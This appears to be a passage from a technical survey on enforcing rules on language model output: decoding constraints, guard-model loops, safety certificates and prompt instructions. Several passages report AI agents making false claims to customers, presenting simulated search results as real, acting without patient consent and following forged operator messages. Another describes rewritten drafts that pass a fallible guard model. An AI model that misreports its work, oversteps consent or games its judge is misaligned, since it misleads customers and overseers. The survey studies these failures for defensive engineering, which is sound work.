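The weights cannot represent negation, however. Suppose the attribute is "does not promise a refund". "We do not offer a refund" contains every word of "We offer a refund", plus "do" and "not". Each extra word multiplies the score by at most 1, so the denial can never score higher than the promise. The weights also ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish a fee mentioned after a refund from one before it. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers matched the toxicity scores better than the weights did. The method still suits toxicity fairly well because toxicity often depends on particular words, whereas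 a promise usually depends on how the words combine.

TRACE is also a soft constraint. Unless a weight is exactly zero, every text keeps some probability.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues improved the forecast of the continuation by replacing the plain hidden Markov model with their context-aware version, but this lowered the average worst score on GPT-2 only slightly, from 0.163 to 0.152. They also applied the context-aware version to a model that writes captions for hateful memes. It reduced maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, compared with 0.224 for an instruction in the prompt, but raised perplexity from 2.36 to 3.56.

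### Reading drafts before choosing a token

A decoder can use a more capable judge if it gives the judge some text to evaluate. In the lookahead method that Nakshatri and colleagues start from, the decoder takes the few most probable next tokens and has the model continue each for a fixed number of tokens. A reward model then scores how well each draft meets some goal. The decoder keeps the first token of the best draft, discards the rest and repeats the process for the next token.

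For instance, after "We will send your money back", one draft might continue "less a $5 fee" and another "by Friday". A judge trained on the refund rule could prefer the first without any list of keywords. But the method picks the best of a few drafts, which may all break the rule.

Comparing several candidates is also slow. With five candidates and drafts of 20 tokens, the model writes 100 extra tokens for each token it keeps. Nakshatri and colleagues therefore have a small model write a single draft, which the large model checks in one pass. If the large model accepts enough of the draft and the reward model scores it well, the decoder keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects. Otherwise, the decoder has the large model propose a token or goes back to comparing several candidates.

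They tested the methods on 2,000 conversations in which a person tries to get harmful answers. The compute figures are relative to greedy decoding and count calls to the language models but not to the reward model.

| Large model | Harmless: greedy | Harmless: full lookahead | Harmless: small-model drafts | Cost: full lookahead | Cost: small-model drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 80.3% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 14.7× | 1.2× |
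| Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1% | 87.6% | 82.2% | 14.0× | 4.1× |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 91.8% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 15.4× | 2.5× |

The small-model drafts achieved more than half of the improvement with a fraction of the computation. However, another classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged harmlessness, and Nakshatri and colleagues found it to be 94 percent reliable at identifying safe responses. The main measures, harmlessness and speed, don't show whether the answers were still fluent or useful.

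Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use no drafts in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They train a small classifier on the language model's internal representations to predict whether the finished response will be safe. The decoder samples a token and redraws it if the predicted chance of a safe response is below a threshold c. If a fixed number of tries all fail, the decoder keeps the token with the highest predicted chance.

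The method limits how often the decoder interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the predictions were exact and the model were safe with probability p on every prompt, the share of safe responses affected would be at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p

With c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that is 11 percent. The figure is low because a response that ends safely has seldom passed through a point where a safe ending was unlikely. Real predictions are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of safe responses. There is no matching limit on how many unsafe responses get through.

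In one set of tests on three datasets, the share of harmless responses rose from 84 to 93.5 percent, 76 to 93.5 percent and 86 to 92.5 percent. The settings allowed interference with up to 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe responses, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final responses, so the experiment shows how well the decoder met that model's standard of harmlessness.

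### Checking each claim and going back

Waiting until the model has finished a sentence gives the judge something complete to read. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a guard model, a classifier trained to flag unsafe text, and run it at the end of each claim:

1. The language model writes as usual.
2. When a full stop, a line break or a similar token becomes probable enough, and the claim has reached a minimum length, the decoder treats the claim as complete.
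3. The guard model reads the request and everything written so far, and scores "safe" and each category of harm. If "safe" does not beat the highest harm score by a set margin, the decoder deletes the claim and returns to the end of the previous one.
4. The language model writes the claim again. If it makes too little progress, the decoder adds random disturbances to the model's stored representation of the text to produce something different.

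*CARE* (2025) describes a similar loop that holds back a short buffer of tokens, so the user never sees text the decoder later deletes. The loop stops after a maximum number of attempts, even if the guard model still rejects the text.

This design suits prohibitions. If a bank's assistant must not promise a loan, the decoder can delete the sentence with the promise. Kang and colleagues assume in their analysis that once the guard model rejects part of a response, it would reject every continuation. The refund rule violates this assumption because a later sentence can still add the fee. If the guard model applied the rule after each claim, the decoder would delete an acceptable opening.

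Kang and colleagues also state that, without the random disturbances, their method samples exactly from the model's distribution restricted to texts that the guard model accepts, but this is not true in general. In the earlier example with openings A and B, if each opening and each ending counts as a claim, and the guard model accepts both openings but rejects endings without the fee, the decoder rewrites only the ending. As a result, 90 percent of replies still open with A, whereas exact sampling would give 9 percent. This is the same distortion that masking causes, but at the level of sentences. The distortion doesn't appear in their proof because the proof leaves out the division by the chance that a claim passes at each point.

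The experiments used harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the model's safety training. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 generated the responses. C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods tested, which included a safety reminder in the prompt and a filter that picked the safest of ten responses. It took about 7 seconds per response, or less than 5 when the guard model reused its earlier computations, compared with more than 40 for the filter. The filter would have been faster if it had stopped at the first acceptable response. Kang and colleagues measured risk and running time but gave no figures for fluency.

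### What the certificate covers

C-SafeGen also comes with a statistical certificate. The developer fixes the language model, the guard model and all the settings, and then runs the system on a set of calibration prompts. The risk of each response is one minus the guard model's probability that it is safe. From the average risk R̂ on N prompts, a formula gives an upper bound r. With confidence 1 − δ, the average risk on new prompts is at most r. One of the two inequalities that Kang and colleagues use finds the r above R̂ that solves

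R̂ · ln(R̂ / r) + (1 − R̂) · ln((1 − R̂) / (1 − r)) = ln(1/δ) / N

The other uses the binomial distribution, and the certificate takes the lower of the two results. If the average risk is 5 percent on 100 prompts, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 12 percent. With 1,000 prompts and the same average, it is about 7 percent.

The proof by Kang and colleagues limits the average risk, although their wording of the theorem seems to limit the risk of each response. A system with a certified risk of 12 percent can therefore produce some responses that the guard model scores as almost certainly unsafe.

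The bound also requires the calibration prompts and the later ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar requests or new attacks may break this condition, and that the certificate depends heavily on the guard model's quality. The calculation does not depend on how the system generates text. Kang and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for all six methods, including the prompt and the filter, so the certificate is not an advantage specific to constrained decoding.

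### Agreement with the judge

The certificate limits the guard model's average score but not the rate of harmful responses, and rewriting can widen the gap between the two. Suppose that nine in ten drafts of a claim contain a forbidden promise, and that the guard model misses 5 percent of those and never flags an acceptable claim. Each draft then has a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 probability of being bad and passing, and a 0.1 probability of being good and passing. If the decoder rewrites until a draft passes, 0.045 / 0.145, or 31 percent, of accepted claims break the rule, although the guard model has approved all of them. A filter that blocked the first failure instead of retrying would let through a bad claim 4.5 percent of the time but leave most customers without an answer.

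Guard models are sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example in which a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 0.41. They had a small language model reword a set of responses and kept the versions that that same model judged equivalent in meaning. The table covers the two guard models that Kang and colleagues used. The first three columns show how often at least one rewording reversed the verdict, grouped by the original score. The last shows agreement with human labels of safe or unsafe on the responses in the BeaverTails dataset.

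| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Uncertain | Clearly safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% | 72.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% | 47.7% |

Half of the responses that Llama Guard confidently scored as unsafe had at least one rewording that it scored as safe. A decoder that rewrites rejected claims is searching for such a wording. Any single rewording is less likely to change the verdict, and some rewordings may have changed the meaning, since a small model checked them. ShieldGemma's low accuracy may partly reflect a different definition of harm. Even so, ShieldGemma was the guard model in Kang and colleagues' main comparison, so a low certified risk there does not mean that people would find the responses safe. Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training guard models to give similar scores to rewordings of the same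 response. Llama Guard's average rate of reversals fell from 44.5 to 24.7 percent, and its accuracy rose by two points.

Even a mathematical proof of safety can depend on a learned judge. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prove that a decoder can be safe with a probability approaching one. Their system starts with a safety budget, subtracts a harm score for each addition to the text, and heavily penalises any text that uses up the budget. In their experiments, learned models supply the scores, so "safe" means that the total of those scores stays within the budget. The proof also applies to an ideal solution, while the practical version searches a limited number of continuations. The practical version produced safe responses 91.04 percent of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100 percent of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which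 had already had safety training.

In all these systems, the logic or the search can guarantee at most that the judge accepts the output. The output can still break the rule if the judge is wrong, and an output filter that uses the same judge has the same weakness.

### Confining the error

Dividing the work this way still helps, because the learned part only has to answer simple questions. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026) applies this idea to finished records of what agents did. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a hotel that starts on the day of arrival. A program or a language model extracts facts such as a total of $750, arrival on March 16 and hotel check-in on March 15. A solver then combines them and finds that the trip is within budget but the hotel starts a day too early.

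On one safety benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 judged GPT-4o acting as an agent, and its overall verdicts were 58.0 percent accurate. Giving the judge organised facts raised accuracy to 62.3 percent, letting it write checking programs raised it to 68.7 percent, and extracting facts and passing them to a solver raised it to 77.3 percent. This suggests that combining facts is a large source of error and that a solver can remove it. The correct answers came from a vote among three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so accuracy again means agreement with learned judges.

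Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors came from breaking the user's request into conditions and from extracting facts from the record. A developer can measure extraction errors by having people label a sample of texts and counting the judge's mistakes. For the refund rule, this would mean checking how often the judge recognises a promise of money back. When the rule is an instruction in the prompt, it is harder to tell whether the model failed to recognise the promise or recognised it and did not follow the rule. Errors in the conditions are harder to find, because a judge can answer every question correctly while the specification leaves out the one that matters.

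Small errors also add up. If a rule depends on ten facts and the judge gets each one right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right only 82 percent of the time. A judge's error rate on ordinary replies also may not hold for replies that a decoder has rewritten until they passed. The sample for human labelling should therefore come from the complete system with the guardrail running.

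The inequality behind C-SafeGen's certificate works just as well with human labels. The risk is 1 if people judge that a reply breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If they find no violations in 1,000 replies, the violation rate is at most 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies to the rule as people understand it, provided that later requests resemble the sample.

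## What enforced constraints do to the quality of answers

A reply can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, and sometimes the constraint causes the error. Even when the mask works as designed, it may leave the model no room to work out the answer, or it may rule out the right answer or make it less likely.

### No room to reason

Suppose a model has to decide whether a customer may have a refund, and the mask permits only "yes" or "no". The decision may depend on the purchase date, the type of product and an earlier partial refund. Without the mask, the model could reason through these factors in writing first, instead of having to decide in a single token.

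A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, since it passes the text through a fixed number of layers however hard the question is. Writing out steps lets it do more computation, because each step becomes part of the prefix and later steps can build on it.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that when constraints permit only a finite set of answers, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Most researchers believe that this class excludes some fairly simple problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The limit disappears if the model may write intermediate steps, because for any step-by-step procedure, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out by writing one token per step.

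The remedy is to let the model reason freely first and require only the answer that follows to fit the grammar G. This replaces G with R G, where R stands for the free reasoning.

The proof doesn't cover constraints that permit infinitely many outputs. It concerns problems that grow indefinitely, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular model will get a particular refund decision wrong. The same limit can also apply to prompting, because a model that obeys an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" has just one token to work with.

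CRANE constrains only marked parts of the output. It prompts the model to put its formulas between the markers << and >>. The mask enforces the grammar from the opening marker to the closing marker, and the model writes freely everywhere else.

Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models on maths word problems with variables in place of numbers, so that each answer was a formula. These are the averages across the models.

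| Method | Correct | Valid formula | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, answer only | 27.0% | 86.0% | 38 |
| Constrained throughout | 28.3% | 96.2% | 26 |
| Unconstrained, with reasoning | 31.6% | 88.9% | 185 |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 93.7% | 196 |

The fully constrained models did no worse than unconstrained models that also answered directly, but they did worse than models that reasoned first. This suggests that the missing reasoning caused the loss. CRANE combined reasoning with mostly valid formulas, but it wrote more than seven times as many tokens as the fully constrained method. It also can't constrain a formula that the model writes without the opening marker.

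In a second test, three models translated English arguments into formal logic. This time the grammar allowed comments, so even the fully constrained models could write out their reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B got 32.0 percent right when unconstrained, 39.4 percent when constrained throughout, and 46.3 percent with CRANE.

A content rule is not enforced in the parts of the output that the model writes without constraints, such as its reasoning. If the customer can read the reasoning, a promise made there counts as much as one in the marked answer. The application therefore has to hide the reasoning from the customer, which is easier with a model such as gpt-oss that writes it in a separate channel.

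### Drafting before constraining

Some outputs, such as tool calls, may have to follow a format from the first token, which leaves no place for free text. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, move the reasoning into a separate step:

1. The model writes an unconstrained draft, with its reasoning and its answer.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, receives the question and the draft and writes the final output under the mask.

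Only the second output goes to the user or the application, so the guarantee is the same as for ordinary masking. The draft lets the model reason before it answers in the required format. According to Reddy and colleagues, it also makes the format less disruptive. A model that would begin "The answer is 14" gives very little probability to an opening brace. If the mask forces the brace, the model has to continue from text it was unlikely to write, which may make its later choices worse. Once the draft contains the answer, the model is more likely to produce the required format by itself, so the mask has less to change.

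The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the required JSON format.

| Model | Format requested in the prompt | Constrained decoding | Draft, then constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.1% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
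| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The two smallest models gained about 24 points from drafting, while the larger ones gained between 2 and 11. The pattern was less regular on harder competition problems, where the 14B model gained 11 points and the 7B model gained 9. On GSM8K, the 14B model did worse with constrained decoding and no draft than with a plain request in the prompt.

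Drafting takes a second pass through a model, but it improved accuracy more than majority voting did. Averaged across models, one draft followed by one constrained answer scored about 78 percent on GSM8K, compared with about 73 percent for a majority vote among 13 constrained answers. The model that writes the constrained answer can also be small. A 1.5B model working from a 7B model's draft scored about 91 percent, more than the 14B model under constrained decoding alone.

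These experiments do not separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of a format that the model already expects.

### Losses from the prompt and losses from the decoder

A developer who enforces a format usually also describes it in the prompt, and the description itself can make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format such as JSON or XML, then added a mask to enforce the format without changing that prompt.

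Across six open models and three sets of reasoning problems, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with a token mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 had one with the prompt request alone. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but did not make the answers more accurate.

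The drop in quality is again probably due to a lack of reasoning. The formatted answers were shorter in 71 percent of cases, and correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed most. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11.

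Newer commercial models had mostly overcome the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. But when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell from 88.9 percent to about 30 percent, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It had no such trouble with JSON, perhaps because its training had concentrated on that format.

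If the formatting request causes most of the loss, removing it from the prompt should help. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) tested this with a method based on Ctrl-G. The prompt contains only the task, while an automaton and a hidden Markov model steer the output towards a required phrase, "The final answer is". On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.2 percent this way, compared with 82.3 percent when the prompt requested the phrase and 81.3 percent with a mask. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the advantage over prompting was only 1.2 points.

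The original Ctrl-G scored only 61.6 percent with Llama. Its hidden Markov model was trained on text written without instructions, which poorly represented Llama's answers to questions. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on responses to instructions instead.

### When the constraint removes the right answer

A content rule may make some answers impossible, whereas a format rule leaves every answer available in some form. The clearest case comes from *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026), which investigated an agent that had stopped using its tools. The developers had required its final report to be a JSON object, which has to start with a brace. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, so the mask enforcing the JSON requirement made tool calls impossible.

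In tests with six open models, enforcing a schema during generation reduced the share of runs with a tool call from 100 percent to zero. Neither instructions to use a tool nor further training helped, because the mask is applied after the model has assigned its probabilities. The reports looked valid, but some had empty fields, and one presented "Simulated Web Search Results" although the model had not searched for anything. GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, kept calling tools under the same settings, so tool calling and schema enforcement can work together. Li and colleagues restored tool use in the open models by letting the agent finish its tool calls first and applying the schema only to the final report.

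The opposite error is to give the assistant a list of tools without letting it choose none of them. If a customer asks a legal question and the mask permits only "issue refund" and "cancel order", the assistant has to take one of those actions.

Adding "None" to the list makes declining possible, but the model may still decline less often than it would without the list. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with 200 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same wording and came with ten tools, but only one of the two lists included a suitable tool. For the other, the correct answer was "None", and the prompt said so. Lee kept the prompt identical and changed only the decoder:

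- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **Stopped:** the model wrote freely, but the output ended at the first line break.
- **Listed:** the output also had to be one of the ten tool names or "None".

Three sizes of Qwen3 answered the requests in English and Korean.

| Model and language | Correctly declined: free | Stopped | Listed | Chose the right tool: free | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
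| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Compared with free generation, the list clearly reduced how often the models correctly declined in four of the six cases, by as much as 29.5 points, but it improved their choice of tool in all six. Much of the 4B model's improvement came from a change in the form of its answers. Its free answers often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong, and the list forced it to name one.

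In the stopped condition, which ended the output at the first line, the smallest model scored 20 points lower in Korean than in the free condition. The list then raised its score by 19.5 points. Comparing only the free and listed conditions would have shown almost no change and hidden both effects.

Across all the tests, the list turned 698 wrong outputs from the stopped condition into correct decisions to decline. Because 545 of those outputs contained no readable answer, the restored points mostly did not reflect better judgment.

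A model can decline less often under a constraint even when "None" is still on the list. Suppose that no tool fits, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "There", as in "There is no suitable tool", 0.15 to "None" and 0.25 to the name of one tool. Without the mask, greedy decoding picks "There" and the model declines. The mask removes "There", which leaves the tool's name with 0.62 and "None" with 0.38, so the model calls the tool. In Lee's two larger models, the list overturned correct decisions more often when it removed more of the probability at the first token. The smallest model showed no clear pattern.

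A list of permitted names does not always make models decline less often. The list in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) also included "None". Correct declining fell from 83.6 to 60.9 percent with Qwen2.5-3B and stayed at 78 percent with the 7B version, but it rose from 43.6 to 72.3 percent with Llama3.2-3B and from 53.5 to 66.2 percent with Llama3.1-8B. The models that had been worst at declining improved the most. Lee's results for 16 models show a similar tendency.

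All of these models are small. Lee also presented the requests as raw text to be continued. A deployed assistant would use a chat format, and in that format the same models produced far fewer unreadable outputs. The losses may therefore differ in size for larger models or in ordinary deployments.

### How both findings can be true

The decoder losses of 1.6 and 29.5 points describe different constraints. A model that has to answer in JSON can still give any answer, whereas a list of tools determines which answers exist and which wording counts as declining. For this reason, *The Format Tax* explicitly excludes function calling from its conclusions.

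The studies also measured different things. Lee used the same prompt in all three conditions, so any harm from the prompt's instructions affected them equally and does not appear in the differences between them. Lee also scored declining separately. Across both kinds of request, the list raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, so reporting only overall accuracy would have made the list look helpful.

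That average gives a mistaken action the same weight as a missed one. A customer can ask again if the assistant fails to issue a refund, but a refund sent in error may be hard to recover.

### A safe way out

A specification should therefore always include a safe alternative to acting wherever the model might need one, such as declining, asking a question or handing the conversation to a person. If the assistant can decline only before it starts a refund call, it may have to invent an amount when the customer never stated one. Permitting a value such as "unknown" would let the application stop and ask. SureGen without backtracking had no such alternative when its earlier choices ruled out what the user wanted.

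Lee's results show that including an option to decline among the listed actions is not enough to ensure that a model declines when it should. A developer should test the complete system on requests where no other listed action is right, and report how often it declines separately from how often it picks the right action. Letting the model reason before the list restricts its output may help, as may accepting several ways of declining.

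Whoever sets the constraints could also use them to exclude refusals, so the power to set them needs protection too.

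## Instructions in the prompt as guardrails

An instruction in the prompt makes some answers less likely but leaves all of them available, whereas a constraint on decoding can remove a needed answer. Instructions are therefore flexible, but the model may break the rule.

### How an instruction changes probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token and converts the scores into probabilities:

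p(v | prefix) = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

An instruction can change these scores, but e^z is positive for any finite score z, so no instruction can lower a probability to exactly zero. Suppose the model has a 0.7 probability of ending its reply after "Your refund is on its way", and an instruction to mention the fee lowers this to 0.01. One in 100 replies that reach this point will still end without mentioning the fee. Many applications sample only from the most probable tokens, which may exclude a token this unlikely, but only as long as the model keeps ranking it low.

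Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the effect on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana asked the model 2,500 questions, such as what the capital of France is, that each had an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model answered each question 16 times.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
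| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The ban clearly had some effect, since the words in the last row had a probability of at least 80 percent without it. But the model broke the ban most often where the word was most natural. Naming the word can also make it more likely. The instruction raised the banned word's probability in 27 percent of the questions where the model's top answer still contained it, compared with 13 percent of those where the ban succeeded. The test was hard because the model had to answer in one word and the ban excluded the best one.

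### Compliance as a frequency

A developer who relies on a prompt needs to know how often the model follows it. If each reply has a 99 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that 100 replies all comply is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each reply would need about a 99.9 percent chance of complying.

In practice, whether a model breaks a rule depends on the request, so failures are not independent. Suppose a model always breaks the rule on one kind of request in 100 and never on the others. It complies 99 percent of the time on average. But if all of a company's customers send the same kind of request, the company has a 99 percent chance of no violations in 100 replies and a 1 percent chance of 100 violations. One violation can also lead to more in the same conversation, because it becomes part of the prefix and the model may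 imitate it.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, found that violation rates differed widely between kinds of request. They ran 19 models on 41 tasks in a simulated company on October 22 and 23, 2026, with three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each committed violations in 22 percent of their runs. But on refunds and order support, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On tasks with confidential fields or misleading documents, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12.

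These figures cover more than obedience to a prompt. Most of the tasks stated no rule, and the most common violation was a false claim, such as telling a customer that a failed update had gone through. In one refund task, the operator's instructions told the agent to say that a request was with the finance department when nobody had sent it there, so obeying them was a violation. Only 13 of the 918 runs with violations involved an action forbidden by a policy the model had read.

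In a September 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in a test does not establish reliability across settings.

### What a prompt does well

A prompt needs no formal specification or access to the model's probabilities, and it also lets the model plan. If a mask bans "Paris", the model may write "The capital of France is" before the mask takes effect, and then have to name the wrong city. If the prompt states the ban, the model can write "the city on the Seine" instead.

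Simple rules can work very well in a prompt. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them for something the rule forbade. Without the rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47 percent of runs. With the rule still in context, they never did so in 189 runs. A larger test with five of the models also found no violations, but its 95 percent confidence interval extended to 1.4 percent. If the true violation rate were that high, the chance that 100 independent replies would all comply would be only 24 percent.

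A prompt can also state rules that nobody knows how to formalise, although the model may not follow them. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which GPT-4o, an old model, helped people reflect on their careers. The agent kept to its limit on reply length, but it praised people in half of its turns despite instructions not to flatter them, and almost never challenged them despite instructions to do so gently. A reply that fails to challenge someone when it should looks normal on its own, so nobody notices that the agent has broken the rule. Nepal and colleagues recommend that developers write instructions that can be checked against transcripts, and then check whether the agent followed them.

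Better models can make the same prompt more reliable, but progress is uneven. In the October 2026 test, the violation rate fell from 37 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 22 percent with Opus 5.5, but Claude Sonnet 5 committed violations in more than half of its runs and did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. Larger models can also be worse at resisting a user who contradicts the operator. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), an August test of models that process images and text, scores for following the operator's instructions in such conflicts fell from 19.1 with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 8.4 with the 32-billion version. The paper attributes this to the larger models' greater tendency to follow users.

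Operators can try to strengthen their instructions against such conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, July 2026) found that this helped some models more than others, and that the benefit depended on how the conflicting instruction reached the model.

Like masks, instructions can make answers worse. In the August test, adding operator instructions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's task accuracy from 83.1 to 52.4.

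### How much the wording matters

The format of a rule in a prompt may matter less than its content. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Tang wrote the rules in three formats: full sentences (averaging 428 characters per task), short phrases (154) and coded tags (122). Across 247 completed runs, compliance was 97.0, 96.3 and 97.2 percent, respectively. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between full sentences and tags ruled out an effect of more than about three percentage points.

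The type of rule made a larger difference. The models followed ordinary rules 99.8 percent of the time, but rules that went against their usual way of programming only 90.5 percent of the time. Most of the failures came from two web page tasks, where the models wrote visual styles directly into the code instead of using a separate stylesheet in 17 of 21 runs on the first task and 19 of 21 on the second. The first task also required a single output file, which conflicts with a separate stylesheet, so the prompt may have caused some of the failures.

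A follow-up tested one model on eight other unusual prohibitions, and the model broke only one, a ban on the Python library urllib. It avoided the library for fetching web pages but used it in all nine runs to split web addresses into parts. This fits Rana's finding that bans fail most often when they forbid what the model would naturally write.

The number of rules also matters. *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, all of which a program could check. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed all of them, in any of four prompt formats. Small error rates can explain much of this. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time, independently, would follow all of them in only 1.7 percent of its replies.

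Wording has more effect when it gives the model new information. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing agents that had to use certified suppliers for orders above $1,000. When the prompt said that a regulation "requires" this and gave no competing incentive, most models complied every time. Adding details of the penalty substantially reduced compliance in every model, possibly because a stated penalty makes breaking the rule look like a trade-off. The models had rarely overlooked the rule, since their written reasoning mentioned it in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations.

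### Long conversations

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models stop following prohibitions over a conversation but keep following positive duties. The 4,416 trials covered 12 models in spring 2026. Each model helped debug a web application and, at its second turn, read a file with three duties and five prohibitions, all about format or wording. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. The table shows compliance in trials without extra tool descriptions.

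| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | End with an audit tag | 47% | 40% | 33% |
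| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The title's claim is too broad for these results. Compliance with some prohibitions fell sharply, but compliance with others did not, and from the start Qwen often failed to perform one required action. Gemma followed every rule in all of these trials. Gamage recorded results for each rule over time for only four of the 12 models, and did not test security rules such as a ban on revealing passwords.

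Gamage's preferred explanation is that the model pays less attention to the rules as text accumulates. Another possibility is that the model copies its own earlier replies. An incident number in those replies gives it an example to follow, whereas the absence of bullet points does not. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at intervals but reports no test of this.

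Chen's experiments concern a different problem, in which the rule disappears. Software that runs agents often replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, which may leave out the rule. The violation rate rose from 0 to 30 percent after such a summary. It was 38 percent when the summary left out the rule, but stayed at zero when the rule was kept. One model, GLM-5.1, followed the rules every time in a long conversation without a summary, so length alone did not cause the violations.

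Keeping the rule in a system message, a block of operator instructions that the software does not summarise, prevented the increase. So did reinserting the rule after each summary, which took about 47 tokens. But when a later message, forged to look like an operator update, cancelled the rule, violations rose to 17 percent. Telling the model that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced the rate only to 10 percent. An automaton or solver formula is stored outside the prefix, so summaries and forged messages cannot change it.

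Agents also break rules they have read recently. *BABA-Bench* (October 2026) tested agents that arrange care on a patient's behalf. The agents read the instructions on consent in 76 percent of runs but still often acted without permission. In runs that achieved every required outcome, the median first breach came 42 percent of the way through, and in 35 percent of these runs the first breach came in the first third.

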